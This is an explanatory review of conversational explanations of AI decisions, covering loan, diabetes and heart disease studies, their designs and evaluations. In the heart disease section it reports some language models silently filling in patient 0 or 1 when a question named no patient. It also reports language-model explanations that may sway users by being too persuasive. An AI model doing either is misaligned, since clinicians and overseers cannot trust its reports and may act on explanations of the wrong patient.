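# Conversational explanations of AI decisions by large language models: benefits and risks for professional users

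## What a conversational explanation is and how it is built

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models to score people and cases, for example by how likely an applicant is to default on a loan or a patient is to have heart disease. A professional often reviews the score before anyone acts on it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to give this reviewer reasons for the score, and most of its methods present them as a chart or a list of numbers. In a conversational explanation, the reviewer instead types a question in ordinary language, gets a reply, and can ask further questions.

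A conversational explanation usually involves two systems. The explained model produces the score. The dialogue model, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, reads the user's question and writes some or all of the reply. A single language model can do both.

### One loan application

A loan officer is reviewing an application for €18,000 (all figures are invented). The applicant has missed two payments in the past three years and started a new job eight months ago. The explained model puts his probability of default at 0.68, and the bank refuses anything above 0.50. Beside the score, a fixed bar chart ranks the inputs by their weight across all of the bank's applicants. The chart is accurate, but it doesn't explain this applicant's score. The loan officer has to phone him, and she needs to know why his score is so high, why he wasn't approved given his savings, what would happen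 if he borrowed less, what smallest change would get him the loan, and how often the model is wrong.

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts questions like these into nine categories, a "question bank" that designers of later systems have used as a checklist. The researchers then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, and 124 of the 170 user questions raised fitted the categories. The practitioners were speaking for their users, so this is second-hand evidence of what users ask. One practitioner, who worked on a supply chain tool, gave a practical reason for users to ask why a delay is predicted. They can do little about bad weather, but a smaller problem may need only a phone call.

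Feature attribution answers the officer's "why" by scoring how far each input pushed this prediction up or down. SHAP, a widely used method, takes its rule from game theory. It averages how much the prediction moves when an input's actual value becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known. The scores and the model's average output add up to the prediction. Here the average output is 0.30, the missed payments add 0.22, the size of the loan adds 0.14, the new job adds 0.06 and the savings subtract 0.04, which makes 0.68. The scores describe the model's arithmetic and do not establish that missed payments cause defaults.

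A counterfactual explanation is a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction, and the software usually searches for a small one. For this applicant, it finds that a loan of €12,000 would score 0.47, which is an approval. This addresses both "why not" and "what would change it". The missed payments have the largest attribution, but the useful counterfactual does not change them, because nobody can undo them. A search that was free to change them might well suggest a record with no missed payments.

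In what-if analysis, the officer picks the change herself. She tries €15,000, the model returns 0.57, and the decision is still a refusal. This method leaves the least room for dispute of the three because it reruns the model being explained. It can still mislead if she enters a combination of values unlike anything in the training data.

None of these methods covers her last question. An error rate comes from comparing past predictions with what happened, which might show that the model was wrong on 180 of 1,000 earlier loans. Even that figure is incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

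*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) similarly matched questions to methods for a loan approval task. It offered the same methods through a chat and through an explanation dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and controls. A dashboard can hold every answer the officer needs, but she has to know which tab to open and whether a chart concerns one applicant or all of them.

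For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used attribution methods on models for diagnosis or for financial decisions such as loans. Twenty-five of the 26 disliked that they could not hold a conversation with the explanation, and 24 disliked that they could not tell how accurate it was. Dialogue by itself solves only the first of these problems. Few of them are likely to have used a conversational system at the time, so the interviews recorded wishes for one rather than experience with it.

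### Three ways to build the dialogue

**The dialogue model chooses a function, and templates show the result.** The officer types "Why is his score so high?" The software sends the dialogue model her question, some of the earlier conversation and a list of available functions, with each function's purpose and required inputs. The model replies with a function's name and the applicant's number, which form a structured request that a program can run. This is known as function calling. The bank's own server then computes the attribution and displays it using a sentence or chart template. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, built a heart disease system this way, partly to keep patient data away from an outside provider. Their dialogue model never receives the computed result, so it cannot misquote it.

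Errors enter earlier. The model may pick the ranking for all applicants when the officer wanted the one for this applicant. It may also supply the wrong applicant number, so that the officer reads a correct explanation of someone else's score. When a test question named no patient, some of the models that Barbu and colleagues tried filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. The dialogue model also still writes a short free text about what it is going to do. If it calls no function, the officer gets only that text, with no computed result.

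**The dialogue model puts the computed result into words.** A language model still chooses from predefined operations that a program then runs, as in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). The difference is that the result then goes back to the dialogue model, which writes the reply. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, recommend such a language layer for people without technical training. It can fit the answer to the question, whereas a template gives everybody the same wording.

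The dialogue model in *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first determines whether a question requires a function. If it does, the model chooses one of eleven functions and looks for the inputs in the current question, then in the earlier conversation. It asks the user for any inputs that are still missing. The function then runs, and the model writes a reply from the output.

All the selection errors remain possible here, and the wording can add others. A reply might give "unstable employment" as a main reason for the loan refusal when the new job added only 0.06. On two small sets of test questions, Nguyen and colleagues judged 93.6% and 91.5% of replies faithful to the returned output. However, a reply can repeat the computed attribution exactly while the attribution itself misdescribes the explained model. How well an explanation matches what actually drove the output therefore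 also depends on the explanation method, as it does when a template is used. Their procedure also lets the dialogue model answer from its training alone when it classifies a function call as unnecessary.

**The dialogue model answers without a computed explanation.** Suppose the loan officer pastes the application and the score into a general chatbot and asks for the reasons. The chatbot has no access to the model that produced the score. It can write, from general information about lending, that lenders dislike short employment histories, which is true of many lenders but may have little to do with this score.

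The other version is the self-explanation, in which a language model explains its own prediction. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool in which a single language model interprets the user's request, does the task (checking a factual claim, for example) and writes a rationale. This procedure does not ensure that the rationale matches the process behind the answer. The tool also displays computed attributions through templates, so a user can compare them with the rationale. It links to web search results too, which can show whether a claim is true but not why the model called it true.

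Here the entire explanation can be wrong, and the user has no computed result to check it against. Wang and colleagues left user studies for later work, so their paper has no evidence on how people respond to such rationales.

### TalkToModel and its successors

The idea of routing questions to computations is older than function calling. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) presented a system that influenced much of the later work. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. TalkToModel translated each question into a small command language resembling SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, a question about what the model would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index were higher became a chain of operations: filter by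 age, change the index, predict. A language model called T5 did the translating, after training on tens of thousands of automatically generated examples for each new dataset. Slack and colleagues used templates to turn the results into sentences because they wanted to avoid hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the results don't support.

TalkToModel also selected which attribution to trust, a choice many later systems leave to their designers. It computed several attributions, made small random changes to the inputs that each one ranked highest, and kept the attribution whose top inputs changed the prediction most.

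The translation step was the weak part. The best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes and 63.5% of those about credit. These figures fell to 51.2% and 44.6% on questions that combined operations in ways its training examples did not.

In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine learning professionals answered questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and with a dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82.2% found the chat easier and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it. Among the machine learning professionals, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%; one wrote that they would rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. Both groups did better with the chat. Healthcare workers got 91.8% of the questions they completed right, against 66.1% on the dashboard, and the median time per question fell from 158.8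 to 76.3 seconds. Nearly half of the dashboard mistakes came from two questions about the most important inputs for a single patient, where the user had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the inputs.

Newer systems replace the parser with a language model that uses function calling, so they don't need separate training for each dataset. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 94% correct function calls on questions about a building's energy use, compared with 76.8% for TalkToModel. The two figures come from different test questions. The gain also depends heavily on the language model, since two of the four tested scored between 74% and 79%.

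Nguyen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping TalkToModel's explanations and replacing only the conversational part. With the replacement, 30 laypeople answered 92.1% of questions correctly, against 59.0% with the original. The researchers designed some questions to require several turns of conversation, which the original parser handled worst. That probably explains part of the gap between this 59.0% and the high scores in TalkToModel's own study.

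### What a study can measure

Those results mix several outcomes. Satisfaction is the loan officer's opinion of the explanation, such as whether it was clear and quick and whether she would use it again. Understanding is what she can show she knows about the explained model, for instance by predicting how it would score the same applicant with a smaller loan. Trust is her attitude to the system, which a questionnaire can record. Reliance is her behaviour, specifically whether she follows the recommendation. It is appropriate when she follows correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones.

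*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes that good and satisfying explanations give users a better mental picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. This is a hypothesis, and its steps can fail. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither opinions nor tests of understanding are good predictors of how a person and an AI system will perform together.

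Higher trust is not always a gain either. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) gives the extreme case of a user who trusts a model completely and so accepts all its wrong predictions along with the right ones. If the model is wrong on 18 loans in 100, an officer who follows every recommendation will be right on 82 and catch none of the 18 errors, yet she may be very satisfied with the explanations.

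The TalkToModel study measured satisfaction and fairly basic understanding. Participants had to say whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient, but not whether the prediction for that patient was right. Krjutškov and colleagues write that they designed their evaluation around appropriate reliance, but they too mostly asked their participants, three energy specialists, to retrieve predictions and explanations. The specialists scored 93% with the dashboard and 100% with the chat, a difference of one answer out of fifteen.

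To measure reliance, a study has to include cases where the AI's advice is wrong and record what people do with that advice. A study by He and colleagues did this with 306 participants. With the chat, participants showed somewhat better understanding and higher trust, but also clear over-reliance, meaning they followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

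## Healthcare professionals questioning a diabetes risk model

When a model flags a patient as likely to have diabetes, a nurse has to check what in the patient's record produced the score and whether that reason makes medical sense. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to help with both. It puts charts, a chat and references to the medical literature on one screen, and 30 healthcare professionals tried it.

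The diabetes risk model combines many small decision trees. It was trained on data from the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a public set of 768 records with measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). The researchers kept 40% of the records for testing, and the model classified 73.3% of those correctly. They considered this accuracy good enough for a study of explanations, but it limits how far anyone should trust the predictions.

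### The charts

The left of the screen shows the patient's record and how each measurement compares with the spread of values in the whole dataset. Colours mark warning levels for BMI, blood pressure, glucose and insulin. The middle shows the predicted risk and whichever of three analyses the user picks from a menu.

Feature importance shows how much each feature contributed to this patient's prediction, and is computed and selected as in TalkToModel. The recommendations chart starts from counterfactual explanations. TalkToModel's counterfactuals could include a drop in BMI from 37 to 21, or a change of age. The newer system removes impossible changes, splits large ones into smaller steps and labels each step by how feasible it is. Users can then click a button to have the chat turn the steps into actions with a timetable.

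Feature range analysis is the researchers' own addition. The software takes all the records that the model puts in the same class, for example "likely to have diabetes". For each important input, it finds the 25th and 75th percentiles and shows the values between them as the "AI-observed range". If the middle half of the patients in this class had glucose levels between 125 and 165 (invented figures), the chart would show that range beside the one that medical papers and guidelines associate with diabetes, so that a nurse could see whether the two overlap.

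The calculation describes the patients in a class, which isn't quite the same as describing how the model uses glucose. Unlike what-if analysis, it doesn't show how much the risk would rise if this patient's glucose went from 120 to 130.

Two nurses helped shape the design in two online sessions totalling about an hour and a half. They wanted explanations for individual patients and advice they could act on, and the system was changed in response to both requests. They questioned the clinical relevance of a chart in the prototype that showed the model's typical mistakes. They also thought nurses would find it hard to follow another chart, which sorted patients into correct and incorrect predictions. The final screen omits both charts, which were the displays that dealt most directly with the model's errors.

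### One question from the nurse to the source

A typical question in the study was "Can you explain why this patient has been flagged as high risk for diabetes?" A small language model compares the question's meaning with that of questions TalkToModel can handle. If the similarity is above a set threshold, TalkToModel's fine-tuned T5 model parses the question, and the software runs the matching analysis on the diabetes risk model. A nurse might learn that glucose contributed most to this patient's score, followed by BMI.

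She may then want to know whether glucose should carry that much weight. A help button beside the word "glucose" opens a short statement of the medical evidence in the chat, and hovering over a citation displays the reference. The researchers prepared this statement in advance, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to collect evidence from journals, guidelines and large population studies. They checked every reference by hand and stored the results, which protects the nurse from invented references.

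Her answer therefore has two sources. The computed attribution supports the claim that glucose drove this score, and the stored paper supports the claim that glucose matters in diabetes generally. Neither shows that the prediction for this patient is correct.

Now suppose she asks how soon a change of diet might lower the patient's glucose. This resembles none of the supported questions, so the system sends it to Claude Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic. Claude receives the last three exchanges, the patient's measurements and the data in the open chart, including its evidence, and writes a reply from these and its training. TalkToModel would have given an irrelevant reply or said that it did not understand.

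This arrangement covers far more questions, but an unusually worded question about the model can fall below the threshold and go to Claude. If the feature importance chart is open, Claude can use the computed attribution. If the recommendations chart is open, it may have only the patient's measurements and general medical knowledge, and could give a plausible reason that the risk model never used. Samimi and colleagues report no test of how often questions were routed correctly or how often the replies were correct.

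### What the professionals asked and what they got

The researchers recruited 30 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Twenty-three were nurses, two were physicians, two were paramedics and three had other healthcare roles. All but three dealt with diabetes patients at least weekly. The researchers did not formally verify the professions that participants reported, but a test of diabetes knowledge gave some assurance. The sample was fairly large for this field. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that samples of clinicians typically had fewer than 25 people.

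Participants completed four tasks. They first compared two patients and decided, without the chat, whose condition was more critical. They then used the chat to ask follow-up questions about one patient's risk. Next, they identified the most important inputs, compared the AI-observed ranges with the medical ones, and read the evidence for both. In the third task, they examined the steps for reducing a patient's risk. In the last, they asked the chat questions about all the charts. After each task, they rated their satisfaction, understanding, trust, and how well they could act on the information. They also answered open questions.

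Participants averaged 17.3 exchanges with the chat and 5.3 interactions with the charts. Requests to explain the model's assessment made up 30% of their questions, requests for recommendations 23%, and questions about particular inputs 21%. These figures reflect the instructions as well as the participants' interests, since the researchers told them to use the chat in several tasks and suggested topics in the last one. The researchers also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others or strayed from the suggested ones. The results could therefore leave out people who found the chat pointless and stopped using it.

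Of the 30 participants who remained, 29 said the chat helped them explore and understand the explanations. One participant valued being able to ask how certain factors influenced the risk and why the model included them. The system could answer these questions with a justification specific to the patient because it had an attribution for that patient. The range analysis is less specific because, as the researchers describe the calculation, every patient in the same predicted class gets the same range for a given input. The stored evidence is about diabetes in general.

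The recommendations were the clearest disappointment. Twenty-six participants found them too generic, although the system adapted the underlying steps to each patient's measurements. One wrote that "one size fits all approaches DO NOT WORK" and wanted the advice to reflect psychological and economic barriers. A conversation can include such details only if somebody enters them, and the dataset has no field for whether a patient can afford different food. Four participants also wanted clinical information that was missing, such as cholesterol or HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months.

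The range chart also confused people. Eight participants said the chat had helped them understand how the AI-observed range differed from the medical one, but two still found the chart hard to follow and trusted the system less because of it. Another eight distrusted the output because they did not know what data lay behind it. One wrote, "I don't know enough about the datasets the AI is using." Telling users that the model learned from 768 records in one dataset, and how often it was wrong in testing, would help more with this doubt, which a citation about glucose and diabetes doesn't address.

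### Cited evidence and the claim of calibrated trust

Twenty-eight participants said the scientific evidence increased their trust, and 11 particularly liked seeing sources they already knew. Mean trust rose from 3.37 after the first task to 3.55 after the range analysis and 3.88 after the final chat task. Samimi and colleagues conclude that the evidence "calibrated" trust.

Trust is calibrated when it rises if the system is right and falls if it is wrong. A study can measure calibrated trust or appropriate reliance only if it includes wrong predictions. Samimi and colleagues do not say whether the predictions in their tasks were correct, and they do not report deliberately including wrong ones or any participant rejecting a prediction. The model errs on more than a quarter of patients, so they could have used some of its real mistakes. The first task asked participants for a judgement before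 the chat, but the paper describes no second judgement afterwards that could show whether the chat changed anyone's mind.

The rise in the ratings is also weak evidence. The researchers took the trust questions for the first three tasks from one questionnaire and those for the chat task from another, so 3.37 and 3.88 are answers to different questions. All participants rated the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the increase. The first task already included the chat, so its score is not a baseline without one. The same problems affect the increase in rated understanding, from 3.77 to 4.05. Gambetti and colleagues also found that trust generally rose when explanations were added in the studies they reviewed, often along with mental effort.

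Some comments do show a critical attitude. Eight participants said that AI could not replace a clinician's judgement and so did not deserve complete trust. One objected that "just because a paper is referenced does not mean that it is scientifically robust" and wanted to read the source. This sensible objection is the study's best support for the researchers' conclusion, but it expresses only an intention. The paper doesn't report whether the participant opened the source or what he or she would have done on finding a problem.

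Another participant took a reference to mean that the AI's decision rested on evidence and that "it is not generated by the AI system in error." This is a misreading. The model being explained never saw the medical literature, as the researchers point out, and the evidence for glucose would be the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. They also acknowledge that the system mostly presented supporting evidence and left out conflicting findings. A nurse who followed every citation would therefore find mostly reasons to believe the model.

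The range chart has a related weakness. Seventeen participants said that the overlap between the AI-observed and medical ranges increased their confidence. But the researchers had tried a wider band, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and chose the 25th to the 75th partly because it agreed well with the medical ranges, so some of the overlap came from their design choice. Even a genuine overlap describes a group of patients, so it can't show which individual predictions are wrong.

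Other researchers have used designs better suited to a claim about calibration. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, showed 19 intensive care physicians both safe and unsafe AI recommendations and tracked their eyes to see how they responded to the explanations. Their study had fewer participants, but this design can distinguish justified trust from trust in any recommendation that comes with an explanation.

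### Whether plain text would have been enough

Unlike the TalkToModel study, the study by Samimi and colleagues had no group that used a dashboard with the same explanations. Participants may therefore have praised the chat simply because it put the charts into words. Twenty said the chat's text clarified the charts, and 16 valued how quick and easy it was to read. Two expected to need the chat less once they knew the charts. The eight who needed help with the ranges all asked about the same distinction, which two sentences under the chart might have explained.

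In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of AI explanations in heart medicine, cardiologists and their colleagues also had trouble reading a SHAP chart. Several did not understand its axis labels and units, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation resolved the confusion, and most then called the chart intuitive.

Text and chart explanations often differ in content as well as format, which makes them harder to compare. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the two factors by testing members of the public, who stood in for patients, and medical students, who stood in for practitioners. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with a method called Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. When the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept an advantage only when it was shown as text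 and SHAP as a chart. They attributed much of the result to a preference for text.

The most relevant evidence for practising doctors is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians deciding on blood orders before operations. Each participant saw the AI's result in three forms (alone, with a SHAP plot, and with a clinical explanation), in an order that varied between participants. They accepted the AI's advice more readily with the clinical explanation than in the other two conditions. Those who accepted more of the advice also tended to report higher trust, satisfaction and usability.

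So a better explanation can change doctors' decisions without any conversation, though it is less certain what made the explanation better. In a SHAP plot, a low haemoglobin level might have the longest bar, while a clinical explanation can include why a low level matters when a patient is about to lose blood. The clinical explanation adds medical reasoning as well as replacing bars with words, so either change could have made the difference. Greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is sound.

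Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, came closer to isolating the effect of added text. They took seven explanation charts from published work, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that can read images, received each chart with some background on the model being explained. It wrote a short text on that model's purpose, how to read the chart, what the chart showed in this case and the practical implications. The 128 participants, who were recruited online and could not ask questions, saw all seven charts with the text and all seven without, in either order.

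With the text present, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases held when the researchers included only the 75 people who passed all attention and honesty checks. An earlier run with 63 other participants and an older language model gave similar results. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. The increase in understanding is about as large as the one Samimi and colleagues observed between their first task and their chat task. The people, tasks and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but fixed text can evidently produce a gain of this kind.

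People believed they understood more, but Truss and colleagues did not test their comprehension or measure whether anyone caught a wrong prediction. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. The researchers suggest that the text either helped people understand or gave them the illusion of understanding through its logical tone, but they can't tell which from their data.

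A third possibility lies in the language model's instructions, which were to present the explanation as support for human decisions and to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For the circuit boards, the model accordingly wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which the chart alone did not show. This information is a good reason to think well of the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the chart. The circuit boards also had the largest increase of the seven cases in perceived understanding.

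Dialogue should have an advantage over fixed captions when users ask questions that nobody could foresee. A nurse may want to compare two inputs, try a different BMI or ask why a recommended step suits a patient with kidney disease. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give one group only charts, a second group charts with fixed text and a third group charts with a chat, all based on the same computed results. They would also have to include wrong predictions. If the second and third groups did equally well, fixed text would be the better choice, because someone can check it before clinicians rely on it for a patient.

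Checking would need to cover more than factual accuracy. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication on digital health, reported on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also got an explanation, in some cases written by a language model. According to this report, the explanations sometimes did more harm than good, possibly because they were too persuasive.

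## The same heart disease explanations by chat and by dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared a chat interface, the Explainability Assistant, with a dashboard, which the diabetes study did not do. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both to examine the same heart disease model. The two interfaces also used the same explanation methods, so differences in what people found should come mainly from the interface.

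The model being explained is a decision tree, a sequence of tests on a patient's measurements that ends in "disease" or "no disease". The researchers trained it on 237 patients from a public dataset collected at the Cleveland Clinic, using 13 inputs such as age, cholesterol, type of chest pain and maximum heart rate. It correctly classified 80% of 60 other patients. Based on the published error rates, it missed seven of the 28 patients with heart disease and wrongly identified disease in five of the 32 without it.

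The tree applies at most four tests to any patient, so the path through it is already a short, exact explanation. The researchers still used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis because these methods also work on models that people can't read directly. The dashboard was Explainer Dashboard, an open-source program with separate tabs for SHAP charts, individual predictions and what-if sliders. According to the paper, both interfaces also offered counterfactuals, but its description of the dashboard doesn't mention them, so the two may not have been quite equal in this respect.

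### A dialogue model that never sees the results

The Explainability Assistant uses function calling. Its dialogue model chooses which of 20 functions to run, and templates display the results. Each reply from the dialogue model must have exactly two parts, a list of functions to run and a short free-text message to the user. If a doctor asks for the prediction for patient 42 and the features that contributed most to it, the list contains one function that gets the prediction and another that computes the patient's SHAP scores. In the message, the assistant says it will retrieve the prediction and the attributions that explain it.

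The server then runs both functions, and the doctor sees the results beside the free text and the list of functions. The dialogue model never receives these results. When the doctor asks the next question, the conversation history sent to the model contains only the doctor's questions and the earlier function calls.

Barbu and colleagues call this the "Zero-Leakage" response contract, and privacy is one of its purposes. Krjutškov and colleagues' paper on the energy version of the assistant still allowed for sending summarised results to the language model's provider, but the heart disease version rules this out. The name slightly overstates the protection, because whatever the doctor types still goes to the provider, including any patient names or symptoms.

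The contract also keeps the dialogue model from altering or inventing results. That could happen in Nguyen and colleagues' system, where the model rewords the output.

The dialogue model can still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient, but the list of functions may alert the doctor. The template may also help. In the energy version, which Krjutškov described in his 2025 master's thesis, the table of attributions began with the record number. A doctor in a hurry could overlook both the list and the number.

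The free text is a further risk because the dialogue model writes it before any result exists. A sentence such as "I will show how his high blood pressure raises his risk" (an invented example) would assert something that no function had computed. Krjutškov's thesis prints the instructions meant to prevent this in the energy version. They tell the model to comment briefly on what it is trying to do, to use only values the user has given, and to leave unanswered any question the functions can't answer. The server can check that a reply has two parts in the right format, but not that the model followed these instructions.

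The conversation is also limited because the dialogue model can't discuss the table. If the doctor asks why the second factor matters more than the third, the model has no information about which factors those are. It can only run another function or reply that it can't help.

### How often the dialogue model chose correctly

The dialogue model never sees a result, so it can't use an odd result to detect a bad choice. Barbu and colleagues therefore tested six language models on 343 conversational turns before the user study. They wrote a small set of cases by hand, had Claude Opus 4.7 produce more in the same style, and corrected those by hand. A model scored on a case only if it chose the right functions and inputs, or correctly chose no function. Some of the results follow, with the number of cases in brackets.

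| Dialogue model | All cases (343) | Conflicting context (15) | Detail carried over from earlier turns (38) | Missing detail (34) | Unsupported request (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.711 | 0.912 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 dense | 0.895 | 0.200 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.869 | 0.133 | 0.947 | 0.824 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.828 | 0.533 | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.720 |
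| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.790 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.720 | 0.400 | 0.632 | 0.647 | 0.640 |

The best overall score still means 35 errors in 343 cases. This error rate doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in a clinic, because the researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include, and real users may ask a higher proportion of simple or confusing questions.

The top three models perform similarly overall but make different mistakes. In the 15 conflicting cases, the request did not fit the earlier conversation, and the model should have asked for clarification instead of running a function. For instance, a doctor might discuss two men and then ask whether "he" would still be at risk with lower cholesterol. Gemini ran a function anyway in 13 cases. The Mixture of Experts version of Gemma did so in only two, but it was worse at carrying a patient number over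 from an earlier question, which Gemini did well. A model that asks for clarification less often saves the doctor from repeating herself but sometimes explains the prediction for the wrong patient.

The most worrying behaviour occurred when a question named no patient. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek silently filled in patient 0 or patient 1, while neither Gemma model did this. Patient 0 is a real record, so nothing in the displayed result would look wrong.

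Some models also ran functions in response to questions about treatment, prognosis or referral, which the system was not built to answer. A doctor who asks whether to refer a patient might receive the prediction and a table of SHAP scores. The scores would be correct but would not show whether referral is appropriate. The Mixture of Experts model consistently declined such requests and offered its available functions instead. The others declined only sometimes.

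Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the free texts on the 97 cases that called for no function, where the user has only the text to rely on. Gemma's Mixture of Experts model scored 0.94 out of 1 and Gemini scored 0.76. No clinician graded the texts. Any unnecessary function call counted as zero, so the grades depend on how often a model made such calls as well as on how well it wrote.

The user study ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, although it did not have the best scores. The researchers chose it because its connection was more stable, it responded faster under sustained use and it was easier to fit into their existing system. Gemini handled conflicting requests very poorly, but this probably mattered little in the study, because the questions named the patient by number and Gemini got 94% of direct single questions right in the benchmark. It could matter much more in a clinic, where doctors refer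 to patients as "him" or "the last one".

### Five participants out of ten recruits

The researchers recruited ten people and excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonest participation for the €25 reward. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and master's students in fields such as public health and physiotherapy. None was a machine learning specialist. They worked online without supervision.

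Each participant answered six questions with each interface, about different patients. The questions covered the data or model, a patient's prediction, the feature that contributed most to it and whether that feature seemed meaningful, the effect of changing one input, and a further change in the prediction. Participants then rated the interface on five-point scales. Some started with the chat and others with the dashboard. Varying the order improves on the energy study, in which all three specialists used the dashboard first and could have found the chat easier partly because they had already practised.

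Everyone correctly found the prediction and the effect of a single change with both interfaces. Information about the data was harder to find on the dashboard, where two people said they could not find it and one gave only part of it. With the chat, four out of five correctly described the decision tree. These last two results can't be compared fairly, because one question was about the dataset and the other was about the model.

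For the last question, participants looked for a change that would alter the prediction. One person gave up on a dashboard chart, calling it "too inconvenient". All five gave a substantive answer by chat, some of them by using the counterfactual function, which produced ranked suggestions.

The chat scored a median of two points higher than the dashboard on ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding, so at least three of the five participants rated it two or more points higher on each. The two interfaces tied at the median on trust in the outputs and intention to use the interface again. Equal trust is sensible, since the predictions came from the same model. In the energy study, by contrast, all three specialists gave the chat the top mark for future use.

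The participant with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces the same on every scale. Even if the other four all found the chat easier, that could be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Those four were also students and trainees, who can't represent cardiologists, who read charts and test results every day. So the ratings don't establish that healthcare professionals find chat easier, or how much easier. A study this small is better at revealing problems the designers didn't foresee, because one confused participant is enough to show that an interface can confuse people.

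The comments mention several problems of this kind. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care pointed out that general practitioners there do not have one of the model's inputs, the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray examination. The interface also showed cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, while Estonian doctors use millimoles per litre, so they would have to convert a value of 240 mg/dL to about 6.2 mmol/L to interpret it. Neither a chat nor a dashboard solves such problems by itself.

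Participants did not have to decide whether a prediction was right. They answered one question about whether the main feature seemed meaningful, but the paper does not report whether they followed correct predictions or rejected wrong ones. In testing, the model missed seven of the 28 patients with heart disease, and the study does not show whether either interface would help a clinician notice such a case.

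### One patient or all patients

Results differed most between the interfaces when participants were asked which feature contributed most to a patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five participants correctly named resting blood pressure for patient 39. With the dashboard, all five answered "thal" for patient 55. Thal, which the paper describes as thalassaemia status, was the most important input for the model as a whole.

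Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour global. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the two can differ. Its decision tree predicts a high risk of coronary heart disease for a Mr Bender because his body mass index is unhealthy and he drinks more than a stated amount of alcohol a day. The global explanation lists four rules that each lead to a high-risk prediction, starting with heavy smoking. Mr Bender is not a heavy smoker, so anyone who took his main risk factor from the top of the list would give him the wrong advice.

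Barbu and colleagues think the dashboard caused this kind of mistake by placing local and global charts side by side without making clear which one answers a question about a single patient. Chat users don't have to choose, because a function for one patient returns only that patient's scores. This explanation fits the dashboard mistakes in the TalkToModel study by Slack and colleagues. Questions about the top features for one prediction accounted for 44.4% of machine learning professionals' dashboard mistakes, a slightly smaller share than among healthcare workers, so technical training did little to prevent such mistakes.

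Two participants' comments leave some doubt about what went wrong in the heart disease study, however. One wrote "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me." Another answered "thal = 3.0" and added that the average of the population should probably not count. "Average of population" sounds like a label for the model's average output, the starting point of a SHAP explanation for one prediction. The value 3.0 belongs to one patient, and a global ranking would not include it. Both participants may therefore have been reading the correct, local table and been confused by its first row.

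The paper also doesn't report which input had the largest local score for patient 55. If it was thal as well, all five were right. The dashboard result is therefore a plausible sign of confusion between local and global explanations, but it can't be clearly counted as five errors.

Other studies support the general worry. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people who saw each input's overall importance to a model also inferred whether it counted for or against a particular prediction, although the explanation didn't include that information. They were more likely to misread explanations of models that seemed easy to understand.

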